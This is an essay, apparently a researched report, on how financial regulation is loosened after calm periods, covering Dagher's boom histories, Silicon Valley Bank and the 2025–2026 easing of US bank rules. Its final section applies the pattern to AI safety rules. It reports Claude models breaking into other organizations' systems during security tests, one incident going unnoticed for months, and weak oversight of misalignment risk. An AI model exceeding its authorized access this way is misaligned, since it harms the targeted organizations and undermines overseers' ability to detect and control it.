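Dagher also found three political patterns. Most governments preached free markets during the boom while subsidizing credit. Politicians and financiers grew closer, sometimes corruptly. In Spain, for example, former politicians ran many of the savings banks that financed the building boom, and Vicente Cuñat and Luis Garicano found that banks whose chairmen had been political appointees did significantly worse. Finally, the governing party usually lost power after the crash. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed since 1955, was out of office by 1993. Dagher counts one exception in his summary, but his case histories describe two: the British crisis of 1825, after which Catholic emancipation dominated politics, and the dot-com crash of 2000, which hurt few people outside the stock market.

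### What staffing figures can and cannot show

Dagher looked for support for these histories in the staffing and budgets of American financial regulators. Their staff grew sharply in the late 1980s and early 1990s, then shrank almost continuously. By the height of the housing boom in the mid-2000s, it was back to its level of 20 years earlier. It rose again after 2008. Their combined budget, adjusted for inflation, had grown since the 1960s but was flat from the mid-1990s until about the time of the crisis.

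A regulatory cycle would produce this pattern, but part of the decline may have happened simply because the agencies, particularly the FDIC, had finished dealing with the failed thrifts and banks that led to much of the hiring around 1990. The flat budget is harder to explain this way, since the financial industry was growing quickly.

Staffing costs are a misleading measure of how strict Irish bank supervision was during the boom. Those costs rose at the central bank throughout the boom, including after 2003, when the government set up a new financial regulator within it in response to a series of scandals. But the regulator practiced what the government called "light-touch" regulation, setting general principles and letting banks decide how to meet them. It had the power to make bank directors certify that their banks were following the rules, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.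 By 2006 nearly a third of new mortgages covered the full price of the home.

Sweden fits Dagher's account worst. The authorities had removed the main ceilings on lending and interest rates by 1985. Office prices in Stockholm quadrupled between 1980 and 1990, and bank loan losses in the crisis that followed came to about 12 percent of annual national output. Although the loosening came before the crisis, Dagher found little sign that supervision had weakened, that bankers had dictated the changes, or that the government had deliberately fed the boom. A fixed exchange rate also contributed, because the central bank had to raise interest rates to defend the currency. After the crisis, Sweden tightened supervision but went on freeing its markets.

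Dagher suggests that honest and capable institutions spared Sweden the worst of the cycle. Sweden still had a crisis, so removing old controls can be dangerous even where nobody has captured the regulator.

### The booms that nobody studies

Dagher chose his ten booms because they ended in a crash, so his study can show how often rules were loosened before a crash, but not how often they were loosened and no crash followed. Without the second figure, it is hard to judge from the first how dangerous loosening is. Two invented histories of 100 booms show why.

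| | Booms with loosening | Crises among them | Booms without loosening | Crises among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosening makes no difference | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Loosening is dangerous | 40 | 8 (20%) | 60 | 2 (3%) |

In both worlds, a historian who studies only the ten crises finds that governments loosened rules before eight of them. In the first world, this is only because governments loosened rules in most booms, while in the second, a boom with loosening was six times as likely to end in a crisis as one without it.

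A study of crashes omits the quiet decades in which governments kept their rules unchanged. Which episodes count as crises is also debatable. In *Financial Crises*, Hilt (2026) reports that some panics since 1870 were not full crises, judging by bank failures and losses, and that some episodes without a panic might qualify.

The remedy is to study years without crises as well. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (1998), in *Financial Liberalization and Financial Fragility*, did this for 53 countries from 1980 to 1995. They counted a country's financial system as liberalized from the first year the government stopped controlling some bank interest rates. Liberalized systems accounted for 63 percent of the yearly observations but 78 percent of the banking crises.

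Without the first figure, the second can make liberalization look more dangerous than it was. A crisis began in about 5 percent of the observations, so the figures imply a yearly risk of roughly 6 percent in liberalized systems and 3 percent in controlled ones. The risk was twice as high in liberalized systems, but about 94 out of 100 liberalized years brought no new crisis.

The link remained after Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache adjusted for economic growth, inflation, interest rates and other influences. They did not detect it when they looked only at the first three years after liberalization, so the danger seems to build slowly. The link depended heavily on a country's institutions. On a scale of respect for the law from 0 to 6, liberalization multiplied the odds of a crisis by almost six in a country that scored 0 and by about 1.7 in a country that scored 3. In a country with the top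 score, the estimate implied that liberalization slightly lowered the odds, but this is an average, and Sweden still had a crisis.

They also found that banks earned a lower return on equity in liberalized systems. This fits the theory that competition makes a bank's license less valuable and its owners less careful, but two other measures of profit showed no clear difference.

In *Financial liberalization, disaggregated capital flows and banking crisis*, however, Boukef Jlassi and Hamdi found that liberalization did not trigger banking crises in 58 developing countries between 1984 and 2007. This held whether they measured liberalization by changes in the law or by actual flows of money. *Regulation, financial crises and liberalization traps*, by contrast, cites research showing that crises became twice as frequent after 1973. But the postwar system of fixed exchange rates also collapsed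 at that time, so looser bank rules were not the only change.

This evidence has a more basic limit, because freeing interest rates, like removing the American caps on deposit interest, is quite different from cutting capital requirements or sending fewer examiners. A country can do one without the other, as the United States did with commercial banks in the 1980s.

### What prompts governments to loosen

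Abiad and Mody (2005), in *Financial Reform*, studied when governments liberalize their financial systems. They scored 35 economies each year from 1973 to 1996 on six measures, such as controls on credit and interest rates, barriers to new banks, and state ownership. The total ranged from 0 (fully controlled) to 18 (fully liberalized).

Financial policy did not change in more than 76 percent of the yearly observations. Change was more likely during a crisis, but its direction depended on the type of crisis. In a balance-of-payments crisis, when a country runs short of foreign currency, the chance of a large liberalization in a given year rose from 3.1 to 9.7 percent. In a banking crisis, that chance fell from 5.5 to 2.6 percent, and the chance of a reversal rose from 2.3 to 9.5 percent.

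Governments pulled back from liberalizing after banks got into trouble, as the regulatory cycle predicts. But the cycle attributes loosening to complacency, and these governments loosened controls under pressure. Left-wing governments also liberalized more often than right-wing ones, which doesn't fit well with the free-market governments in Dagher's booms.

Researchers do not agree on how banking crises affect reform. *What Determines the Likelihood of Structural Reforms?*, which covers 60 countries from 1980 to 2005, concludes that banking crises speed up financial reform. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what counts as reform, since a government can respond to a banking crisis by strengthening supervision and selling state banks at the same time.

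Abiad and Mody also found that countries that had taken a first step toward liberalization were much more likely to take another, and that no fully liberalized country went back. One reason is that each change created pressure for another. In Japan, the government's need to sell bonds led to demand for a freer market in corporate bonds. Banks then lost business to that market, and the government eventually had to let them into it. This pattern applied to government control over prices and ownership, whereas safety rules have tightened again after crises, at least in the United States.

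Herrera, Ordoñez and Trebesch (2014), in *Political Booms, Financial Crises*, tested the politics of booms more directly. They used a risk-rating firm's yearly score, from 0 to 12, of a government's ability to carry out its program and stay in office. The score tracked opinion polls reasonably well in the four countries where they could check it. In emerging economies it rose by an average of 54 percent in the five years before a severe financial crisis.

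In a wider sample, a typical rise in a government's popularity more than doubled the yearly chance of a banking crisis in an emerging economy, from 3.7 to 8.3 percent. Popularity and credit growth together predicted crises better than either did alone.

Herrera and colleagues explain this with a model in which the government knows whether a boom is sound but voters do not. If the government tightens the rules, voters learn that the boom is unsound and think less of the government. A government unsure of its standing may therefore let a dangerous boom run. It is most tempted to do so where voters are still unsure how competent their leaders are, as in many young democracies.

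The data on rules fit this account for emerging economies. None of the 36 banking crises there followed a significant tightening of financial regulation, and more than a third followed a significant loosening. The pattern was reversed in advanced economies, where governments lost popularity before severe crises and rules became somewhat stricter.

That contradicts Dagher, most of whose cases come from advanced economies. The choice of years may explain part of the conflict. Sweden removed its main ceilings six years before its crisis, so looking only at the last five years before it would miss that change. The data on regulation also stop in 2005, before the final stage of the American, Irish and Spanish booms. And the index combines supervision with matters such as state ownership of banks, so it could easily miss light supervision like Ireland's.

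### Loosening that ended well

American branch banking shows how hard it is to count cases of deregulation fairly. The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 removed most of the remaining barriers to interstate banking, and Dagher reports a consensus among economists that it was an improvement because it let banks spread their risks. But the act also came 13 years before a systemic crisis, so a researcher who counted every loosening in the 15 years before a crisis would list it among the warning signs.

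Dagher himself counts a similar law, the McFadden Act of 1927, as pro-cyclical. It let national banks open more branches in their home cities if the state allowed branching. He writes that few would contest the merits of this change, but includes it because it increased competition while credit was already growing fast. The act also let banks make longer real estate loans and lowered capital requirements in some places. A single law can make banks safer in one way and weaker in another, and a tally of deregulatory laws does not separate the two effects.

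The benefits of liberalization can also outweigh the harm from a crisis. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache found that where interest rates had been below inflation before the government freed them, liberalization was associated with a more developed financial system, even when there was also a banking crisis. Where rates had been above inflation, a crisis roughly canceled the gain.

Canada is hard to reconcile with the view that free markets and long calm must end badly. Its financial system was already largely liberalized in 1973, and in 1996 it was one of three countries with Abiad and Mody's top score of 18. The United Kingdom, which also scored 18, had a systemic banking crisis in 2007, but Canada did not.

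The comparison suggests that freedom from government controls does not by itself determine which countries have crises. It does not show that safety rules are unnecessary, because the score leaves out how much capital banks held and how much they could lend against a house. Canada's national branch networks, which Calomiris and Haber credit for its stability, could also explain the difference. One country's record is not enough to separate these explanations.

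### How strong is each link?

The link from calm to private risk-taking is the best tested, because Danielsson and colleagues' study of stock market volatility included quiet years as well as crises. Surveys also suggest that booms make people trust banks. Dagher found that the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks peaked near the heights of the dot-com and housing booms, and plunged during the thrift crisis and again after 2008. After the dot-com crash, confidence in banks dipped only briefly while confidence in large companies stayed low, so people evidently noticed which firms had let them down. But Dagher had little data on whether people who trust banks also want weaker rules.

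The evidence that good times lead to looser rules is mostly narrative. The repeals of 1825 and 1999 both happened during booms. But Japan, Sweden and South Korea loosened their rules in response to some kind of trouble, as the United States did for its thrifts, and Abiad and Mody's figures suggest that these cases were not rare exceptions.

The strength of the evidence that loosening rules leads to crises depends on the rule. Some statistical studies link freeing interest rates to crises, mainly in countries with weak legal institutions, but others contradict this. For capital requirements and supervision, the evidence comes from individual histories. The most convincing of these include a comparison, such as the one between thrifts and savings banks, which faced the same rise in interest rates under different regulators.

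In the American record, crises clearly seem to lead to stricter rules, but the evidence across countries is mixed. Dagher compared World Bank surveys of bank rules in about 100 countries before and after 2008, and stresses his finding that a costlier banking crisis predicts a stronger regulatory response. His estimates also show that by 2011, countries that had been through a banking crisis had tightened their capital rules less, on average, than countries that had not, although the difference was only weakly significant. Taken literally, the estimates imply that a crisis had to cost about 30 percent of a year's output before a country tightened more than countries without a crisis. The survey may have come too early to capture the full response, because many of the rules written after 2008 were not yet in force.

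## How the rules written after 2008 have been loosened

The United States wrote most of its post-crisis bank rules between 2010 and 2014, and Congress made the first major cuts to them in 2018. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 interrupted the loosening only briefly. By December 2026 regulators had eased leverage limits, stress tests and supervision for the largest banks, and the Federal Reserve was about to vote on lowering their capital requirements.

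### What Dodd-Frank and Basel III required

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. The act brought much of the private derivatives market under regulation and abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had overseen AIG. It also ordered the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. These groups had to plan for their own bankruptcy and undergo regular stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses and remaining capital in a hypothetical severe downturn.

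Basel III, an international agreement from the same year, supplied most of the numbers.

- **Capital:** A bank needed common equity, the shareholders' own money, equal to 4.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. The old minimum was 2 percent. It also needed a buffer of 2.5 percent, and a bank that dipped into the buffer had to limit dividends and bonuses.
- **Surcharge:** Banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide needed extra capital. Eight of them are American.
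- **Leverage:** A separate minimum compared capital with total assets, ignoring risk weights, in case the weights were wrong.
- **Liquidity:** A large bank needed enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and a 2 percent surcharge needed $9 billion of common equity, compared with $2 billion under the old minimum. In 2020 the Federal Reserve replaced the fixed buffer for large American banks with one of at least 2.5 percent that depends on each bank's stress test result.

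### The 2018 law and lighter supervision

In May 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks face stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion. Supporters said that regional banks had not caused the 2008 crisis and should not have to follow rules designed for Wall Street. Seventeen members of the Senate's Democratic caucus voted for the bill. Even Barney Frank, after whom the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act is partly named, thought $50 billion was too low. He was by then a director of Signature Bank, which failed in 2023.

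The law let the Federal Reserve keep stricter standards for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion of assets. In October 2019 the Fed chose instead to exempt most of them from the 30-day liquidity rule and to stress-test them only every second year.

Supervision became lighter too. From 2016 to 2022, the Federal Reserve's supervision staff shrank by 3 percent while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent. Examiners later told Federal Reserve investigators that their superiors had pressed them to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticizing them.

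### How Silicon Valley Bank failed

Silicon Valley Bank served technology startups and the investors who financed them. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, asked Congress in 2015 to raise the $50 billion threshold, arguing that midsize banks like his did not endanger the financial system.

During the technology boom, the bank's deposits tripled, from $62 billion at the end of 2019 to $189 billion two years later. The bank put much of the new money into long-term government and mortgage bonds that paid low, fixed rates. Ninety-four percent of the deposits were uninsured, because most accounts were far above the $250,000 insurance limit.

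Interest rates rose quickly in 2022, and the bank's bonds lost value for the same reason that thrifts' old mortgages had. By the end of the year, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than it had paid for them, and its entire capital was about $16 billion. Accounting rules let the bank leave this loss out of its reported capital as long as it did not sell those bonds. But startups were struggling to raise money and were spending their deposits, so the bank needed cash.

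On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Depositors, many of whom knew one another or shared the same investors, withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. They asked for another $100 billion on the morning of March 10. The two sums came to about 85 percent of the bank's deposits. Regulators closed the bank that day.

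Signature Bank failed two days later. The government then guaranteed all deposits at both banks, and the Federal Reserve offered other banks loans against their bonds at face value, even if the bonds were worth less.

### Managers, supervisors or rules?

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the Fed's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, published in April 2023. He put the bank's managers first among the causes. They had removed protection against rising interest rates, and when their own model showed too much risk, they changed its assumptions. The bank also had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022.

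Supervisors had noticed many of the problems but acted slowly. They rated the bank's management satisfactory through 2021 despite repeatedly finding weaknesses in how it handled risk. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement action but had not delivered it.

Barr also blamed the looser rules. Under the rules in force before 2019, the bank would have had to meet the 30-day liquidity requirement. The review estimated that it would have been about 9 percent short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. It would also have faced a stress test much sooner than 2024, when its first was due under the looser schedule.

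It is less clear that the old rules would have saved the bank. The liquidity rule was designed for a month of withdrawals, but this run took two days. Recent stress tests had mostly modeled recessions with falling interest rates, so they would not have revealed the bank's main weakness. The old capital rules would have made the bank count about $1.9 billion of losses on bonds it might sell, but even they excluded the $15 billion of losses on bonds it planned to keep. Still, under the old rules, a bank short of liquid assets in December would have had to explain the shortfall to its supervisors three months before the run.

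The claim that policy changes had made supervisors timid rests largely on interviews with staff, who had an interest in shifting some of the blame. Randal Quarles, who ran supervision from 2017 to 2021, rejected the claim. Barr had his own reasons to favor stricter rules, although his review also harshly criticized the agency he helped run.

### Why the failure did not lead to lasting tightening

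In July 2023 regulators proposed raising capital requirements for the largest banks by 19 percent, according to Roland (2026), *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks*. Banks with at least $100 billion of assets would also have had to count unrealized gains and losses on bonds they might sell in their capital.

Banks campaigned hard against the plan, and in September 2024 Barr suggested an increase about half as large. Regulators had not finished the revised plan when Donald Trump won the presidential election that November. Barr gave up his supervisory post in early 2025. Michelle Bowman, whom Wall Street had praised for wanting to scale back rules, took it over in June, The Spokesman-Review reported. In March 2026 the agencies formally rescinded the 2023 proposals, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies' Basel III Endgame Mulligan*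 (2026).

The rescue had removed much of the reason for public anger. No depositor at the two banks lost money, and no recession followed. The failures also didn't meet Laeven and Valencia's criteria for a systemic crisis. They cost little, and Dagher's estimates suggest that only a very costly crisis makes a country tighten its rules more than others do.

The proposal was also poorly suited to preventing a similar failure. Most of it came from a 2017 international agreement and concerned risks at the largest banks, such as trading losses, fraud and lawsuits. Opponents could fairly reply that it would have done little to help a regional bank with too many long-term bonds, and they could cite Barr's own review to argue that managers and supervisors were the real problem.

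The replacement proposals of March 2026 would still require more midsize banks to count unrealized gains and losses on some securities, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules*. If regulators adopt this requirement, it will be stricter than the rule that applied to Silicon Valley Bank.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

| Date | Change | Status in early December 2026 |
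|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Large banks can keep a "well managed" rating despite one failing grade | Final |
| November 2025 | Lower leverage requirement for the eight largest banking groups | Final |
| February 2026 | Stress test buffers stay at their earlier levels | In effect |
| March 2026 | New Basel III capital rules for the largest banks | Proposed, vote expected in December |
| March 2026 | Smaller surcharge for the eight largest groups | Proposed, nearing a final decision |
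| March 2026 | Lower risk weights for some loans at most other banks | Proposed |
| April 2026 | Simple capital ratio for community banks falls from 9 to 8 percent | Final |
| By June 2026 | Less weight on examiners' judgment of management in bank ratings | Proposed |
| September 2026 | Public comment on stress tests and two-year averaging of results | Final, averaging starts in 2028 |
| 2026 | Size thresholds that rise with the economy | Under consideration |

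On December 1, Schroeder reported in *Bowman* (2026) that Bowman expected the board to approve the Basel rules that month. The surcharge was also awaiting a final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), although Barr had described it in June as already reduced.

**Capital.** Federal Reserve staff estimated that the March proposals and the stress test changes would together lower required capital by 4.8 percent at the largest banks, about 5 percent at midsize ones and almost 8 percent at smaller ones, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). Mondaq's *Loosening the Reins* reports that, at the largest banks, the Basel rules would raise requirements by about 1.4 percent on average, while the new surcharge would lower them by 3.8 percent. Together these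 two changes make a net cut of about 2.4 percent, so the stress test changes must account for roughly the other half of the 4.8 percent.

The leverage rule used to require the eight largest banking groups to hold capital equal to 5 percent of their total assets and certain other commitments. They now need 3 percent plus half of their surcharge under the international formula. A group with a 2 percent surcharge and $1 trillion of these assets and commitments needs $40 billion instead of $50 billion. The effect on most groups is smaller, because the risk-weighted rules already require them to hold more capital.

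The Federal Reserve will now invite comment each year on its stress test scenarios and on major changes to its stress test models. It will also average each bank's last two results. If a bank's results called for a buffer of 4 percent one year and 3 percent the next, it would need 3.5 percent. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the changes passed 6–1, with Barr voting against them.

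Averaging makes requirements steadier but delays the response when a bank becomes riskier. When the Federal Reserve publishes its models, banks can shift into assets for which the models predict small losses, even if those assets are dangerous. In February, when the board froze the buffers while it revised the tests, Barr complained in his *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) that public comment was already making the tests stagnate.

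Bao (2026), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the Federal Reserve expects the final rules to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level. That is hard to reconcile with the staff estimates from March, in which the stress test changes accounted for about half of the reduction at the largest banks.

American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years* reports that the Federal Reserve announced in December 2024, before Trump took office, that it would change its stress tests, citing changes in administrative law. Complacency therefore does not explain how the stress test changes began. Banking groups sued soon after the announcement to force more public comment. Earlier that year, the Supreme Court had ended the practice of courts deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.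 That deference had helped the Federal Reserve loosen Glass-Steagall in the 1980s, and without it a strict but informal system of tests was harder to defend.

Under the new supervisory rating system, a large bank can fail one of three components (capital, liquidity, and governance and controls) and still count as well managed. In 2022 Silicon Valley Bank's parent company failed only governance and controls, so the new system would have rated it well managed seven months before it collapsed. Barr reports that the share of large banks with this rating has doubled since the end of 2024. The number of "matters requiring attention," which are formal notices that a bank must fix a problem, fell by about half at the largest banks during 2025.

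Banks may have fixed some of those problems, but the definition of "well managed" also changed, so the figures are not proof that banks are run better. The agencies also have fewer staff to check whether they are. National Mortgage News' *Bank prudential regulators Senate testimony* reports significant staff cuts at the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and Barr says staffing at the Federal Reserve is sharply lower.

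**The United Kingdom.** In December 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for the banking system's capital requirements from 14 to 13 percent of risk-weighted assets. It said that banks' assets had become less risky on average and that some large banks mattered less to the system than before. The benchmark, which the committee introduced ten years earlier, guides individual banks' requirements but does not set them directly. The Bank had also delayed its final Basel III rules until January 2027, partly to see what the United States would do. From 2025 it ran its full stress test every two years instead of every year.

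### Is the extra capital worth its cost?

Barr made his fullest case against the American changes in *Deregulating in a Financial Boom*, a speech at American University in June 2026. He called them the most significant deregulation of banks since the 2008 crisis and compared them to buying less insurance, which lowers the premium at once but has a cost only if disaster strikes. He had voted against every change that applied to large banks.

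Barr estimates that the changes together lower required capital by 6 percent, or $60 billion, at the eight largest banking groups, which hold about 60 percent of the industry's assets. He cited research by International Monetary Fund economists that found capital of 15 to 23 percent of risk-weighted assets would have absorbed the losses in most past banking crises in rich countries. Other studies weigh the costs of capital as well as its benefits, and Barr puts current American requirements near the low end of the range they recommend. Most of these studies find that setting requirements slightly too high does little harm to the economy compared with the much greater risk of bank failures when they are slightly too low.

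Officials on the other side accept that banks need capital but dispute how much. In his *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026), Governor Christopher Waller said that capital requirements "are not free." Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do, so a bank that has to fund more of its lending with shareholders' capital may charge more for loans or make fewer of them. Governor Stephen Miran, in a statement at the same meeting (2026), warned that any excess burden could reduce lending to the rest of the economy.

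Bowman's more specific arguments are stronger. The new rules would end a requirement that large banks calculate their capital needs in two ways and meet the higher result. Stress tests and Basel rules can also require banks to hold capital twice for the same trading risk. Bowman testified to Congress in June 2026 that officials had reviewed each requirement separately instead of working backward from a desired total.

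She also objected to thresholds set in fixed dollars. A small bank that grows only as fast as the economy eventually crosses them and has to follow rules meant for much larger banks. Inflation can similarly raise a bank's surcharge score even if its place in the financial system has not changed. In his 2025 speech, Barr warned about rules that weaken because nobody updates them, but rules like these become stricter for the same reason. Correcting them restores the original policy, as long as the correction is no larger than the growth that justifies it.

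Barr conceded part of this in his statement on the March proposals (2026), where he wrote that he still supported many of their provisions. He objected to the lower total capital requirement. Removing a duplicate requirement lowers the total, but regulators could offset that by raising another requirement. Bowman's point about duplication is therefore a stronger argument for simpler rules than for less capital.

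It is also uncertain how much of the freed capital banks would lend. Bao reports that after the 2026 stress test, large banks paid out more in dividends and share buybacks than the previous record, set in 2019. High profits explain some of this, and shareholders can invest the money elsewhere. But banks that could return record sums to shareholders were probably not turning away many good borrowers for lack of capital.

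### Do strict rules push lending outside banks?

Bowman argued that nonbank lenders were taking business from banks without facing comparable rules. Banks made about 60 percent of new mortgages in 2008 but around 35 percent in 2023. Their share of mortgage servicing, which includes collecting payments, fell by half. The proposals would therefore reduce the capital banks must hold for some mortgage business.

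Bowman's figures show that lending moved away from banks, but not why. Capital rules may have contributed, but so may the heavy penalties that banks paid over pre-2008 mortgages and the rise of online lenders. Her argument best supports changing the specific rules that make mortgages unprofitable for banks, and it has little bearing on how much capital a large bank needs for trading.

Barr thinks the growth of nonbanks is a reason to keep banks strong. Banks had promised more than $2.6 trillion of credit to other financial firms in the second half of 2025, so trouble outside the banks could quickly reach them, as it did through the conduits in 2007. He proposed stricter regulation of risky practices at nonbanks and warned that loosening the rules for banks could lead their rivals to take more risk. Bowman agreed that bank lending to nonbanks had grown rapidly, but said banks had tightened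 their standards in response to concerns about these loans. Barr's proposal faces the difficulty that Volcker saw with money market funds in 1981, which is that lenders can invent new kinds of firm faster than officials can write rules for them.

### How much calm does loosening need?

The caps on deposit interest lasted 47 years before Congress voted to remove them, and the Federal Reserve waited 54 years to significantly loosen section 20 of Glass-Steagall. The first major rollback of Dodd-Frank came after only eight years. Congress had already made a smaller one after four years, when it used a spending bill in December 2014 to repeal most of a rule that would have moved some derivatives trading out of insured banks.

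Forgetting cannot explain such early changes, because nearly everyone who voted in 2018 had lived through the crisis as an adult. Learning from quiet years does not explain them well either, because under Aizenman's formula, with the same starting point as in the earlier example, eight quiet years would lower the public's estimate of the yearly risk only from 5 percent to 3.6 percent.

By 2026, the time that had passed since the crisis was one reason for loosening the rules. Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell opened the March meeting by noting that "it has been almost two decades since the crisis" and said that some elements of the rules might need recalibrating (*Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, 2026). Regulators can learn from years of experience which requirements overlap and what they cost, but much less about how many banks would have failed with less capital.

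The rollbacks of 2018 and 2025–2026 fit Barr's account of boom-time loosening better than the thrift crisis did. Banks were earning record profits in 2018, and Bowman described them as strong and very profitable in 2026, so they didn't need looser rules to rescue them. Changes of government also mattered, since both rollbacks came in the first two years of a Trump presidency, although the 2018 law passed with Democratic votes.

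The 1933 rules may have lasted longer because they also protected banks' profits. The rules written after 2008 mostly added costs, so large banks had reason to fight them from the start.

The loosening is still small compared with the earlier tightening. If a bank's requirement is 11 percent of risk-weighted assets, a cut of 6 percent lowers it to about 10.3 percent, far above the 2 percent minimum of 2007. The changes in supervision are harder to measure and could matter more. Silicon Valley Bank met its capital requirements until the week it failed, and the clearest warnings came from examiners.

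## Whether AI safety rules could be loosened because they seem to have worked

The history of bank regulation suggests that governments will write AI safety rules that prevent serious harm, people will take the absence of harm as proof that the danger was slight, and legislators will then weaken the rules. This forecast covers only rules that are weakened because they seem to have worked. AI rules could also weaken because companies lobby, a new party takes office or a rival country catches up.

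The forecast can come true only if rules restrain AI companies for some years, few serious accidents happen, and people cite that record as a reason to loosen them. It is too early to test this fully. Several American states now require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but the oldest of these laws took effect only in January 2026. However, the mechanisms that weakened bank rules may already be at work.

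### Why has AI not caused a catastrophe?

Safeguards may have worked, people may have overstated the danger, or AI models may still be too weak to do much damage. If the models are too weak, the safety is temporary, because developers are working hard to make them more capable.

The best public evidence concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and published a long assessment of their risks in August 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of it for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* covers misaligned models, which act on goals their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards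 or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar conclusion about a different risk, that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed that this risk was very low, because other evidence showed the model could not do the work, but it found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no."

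American banks in 1944 were safe for a comparable reason. They held cash and government bonds, so their record was weak evidence of how they would fare once they lent freely again. AI models are changing much faster than those banks did. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it still rated the catastrophic risk as low.

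Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Voters who see no catastrophe therefore have little evidence for choosing between the explanations, and the simplest is that the danger was small.

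If monitoring is poor, people could loosen AI safety rules after a period that only seemed quiet. A bank run is visible within days, but an AI system can misbehave for months before anyone notices. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what the models did. It did not find the fourth, from January 2026, until August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent summary of the company's assessment, adds that Anthropic overlooked a gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse for eleven months.

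### Competition between companies and countries

Rivalry gives companies and governments a reason to resist rules whether or not anything has gone wrong. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how quickly France changed its position. In 2022 France proposed extending the European Union's planned AI Act to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, but about 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and the French startup Mistral had raised 105 million euros to build such models. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, warned that the cost of complying could kill the company. The final law still covered general-purpose models.

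US officials mention China most often as a rival, much as supporters of repealing Glass-Steagall pointed to London and Frankfurt. Kraus cites an estimate that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing power in 2025 and China about 15 percent, so a country can fear losing a race even when it is well ahead. Countries further behind have more to fear from rules that slow them down.

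Some companies also argue that they must stay ahead to make AI safer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a company that shows how to build AI responsibly can raise standards across the industry, and has far more influence if its models are among the best. On this view, a rule that holds back only the careful company could make everyone less safe. The same reasoning could justify dropping almost any burdensome precaution that rivals do not take. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, even though Amodei had called for a slower pace.

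The caps on deposit interest lasted for decades until market conditions changed. AI companies have competed closely from the start, so pressure to loosen their rules could arise without a quiet period first.

### How companies changed their own safety rules

Before governments wrote binding rules, the leading AI companies published voluntary ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to how capable the company's models become. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the change from version 2.2 to 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He describes flexibility as the new version's main principle.

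*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also covers a debate between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin objected that version 3 abandoned the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also criticized a second, weaker framework, saying it had no binding provisions on the company's internal use of models. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

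AI safety rules that leave out internal use have a serious gap, because the worst known incidents of 2026 happened during testing rather than in products customers were using. Bank capital rules had a similar gap when they left out conduits.

OpenAI's April 2025 policy revision made competition an explicit reason for loosening its requirements. OpenAI said it might relax them if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

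There is little sign that Anthropic loosened its commitments because its models had proved safe. Its rating of the risk from misalignment rose from "very low" to "low" during 2026. A company can also change its own policy without a vote or a public hearing, which makes the policy far easier to change than a regulation or a law. These revisions therefore show how weak voluntary promises can be, but they are poor evidence of what legislators will do with binding rules.

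### What industry money bought in 2026

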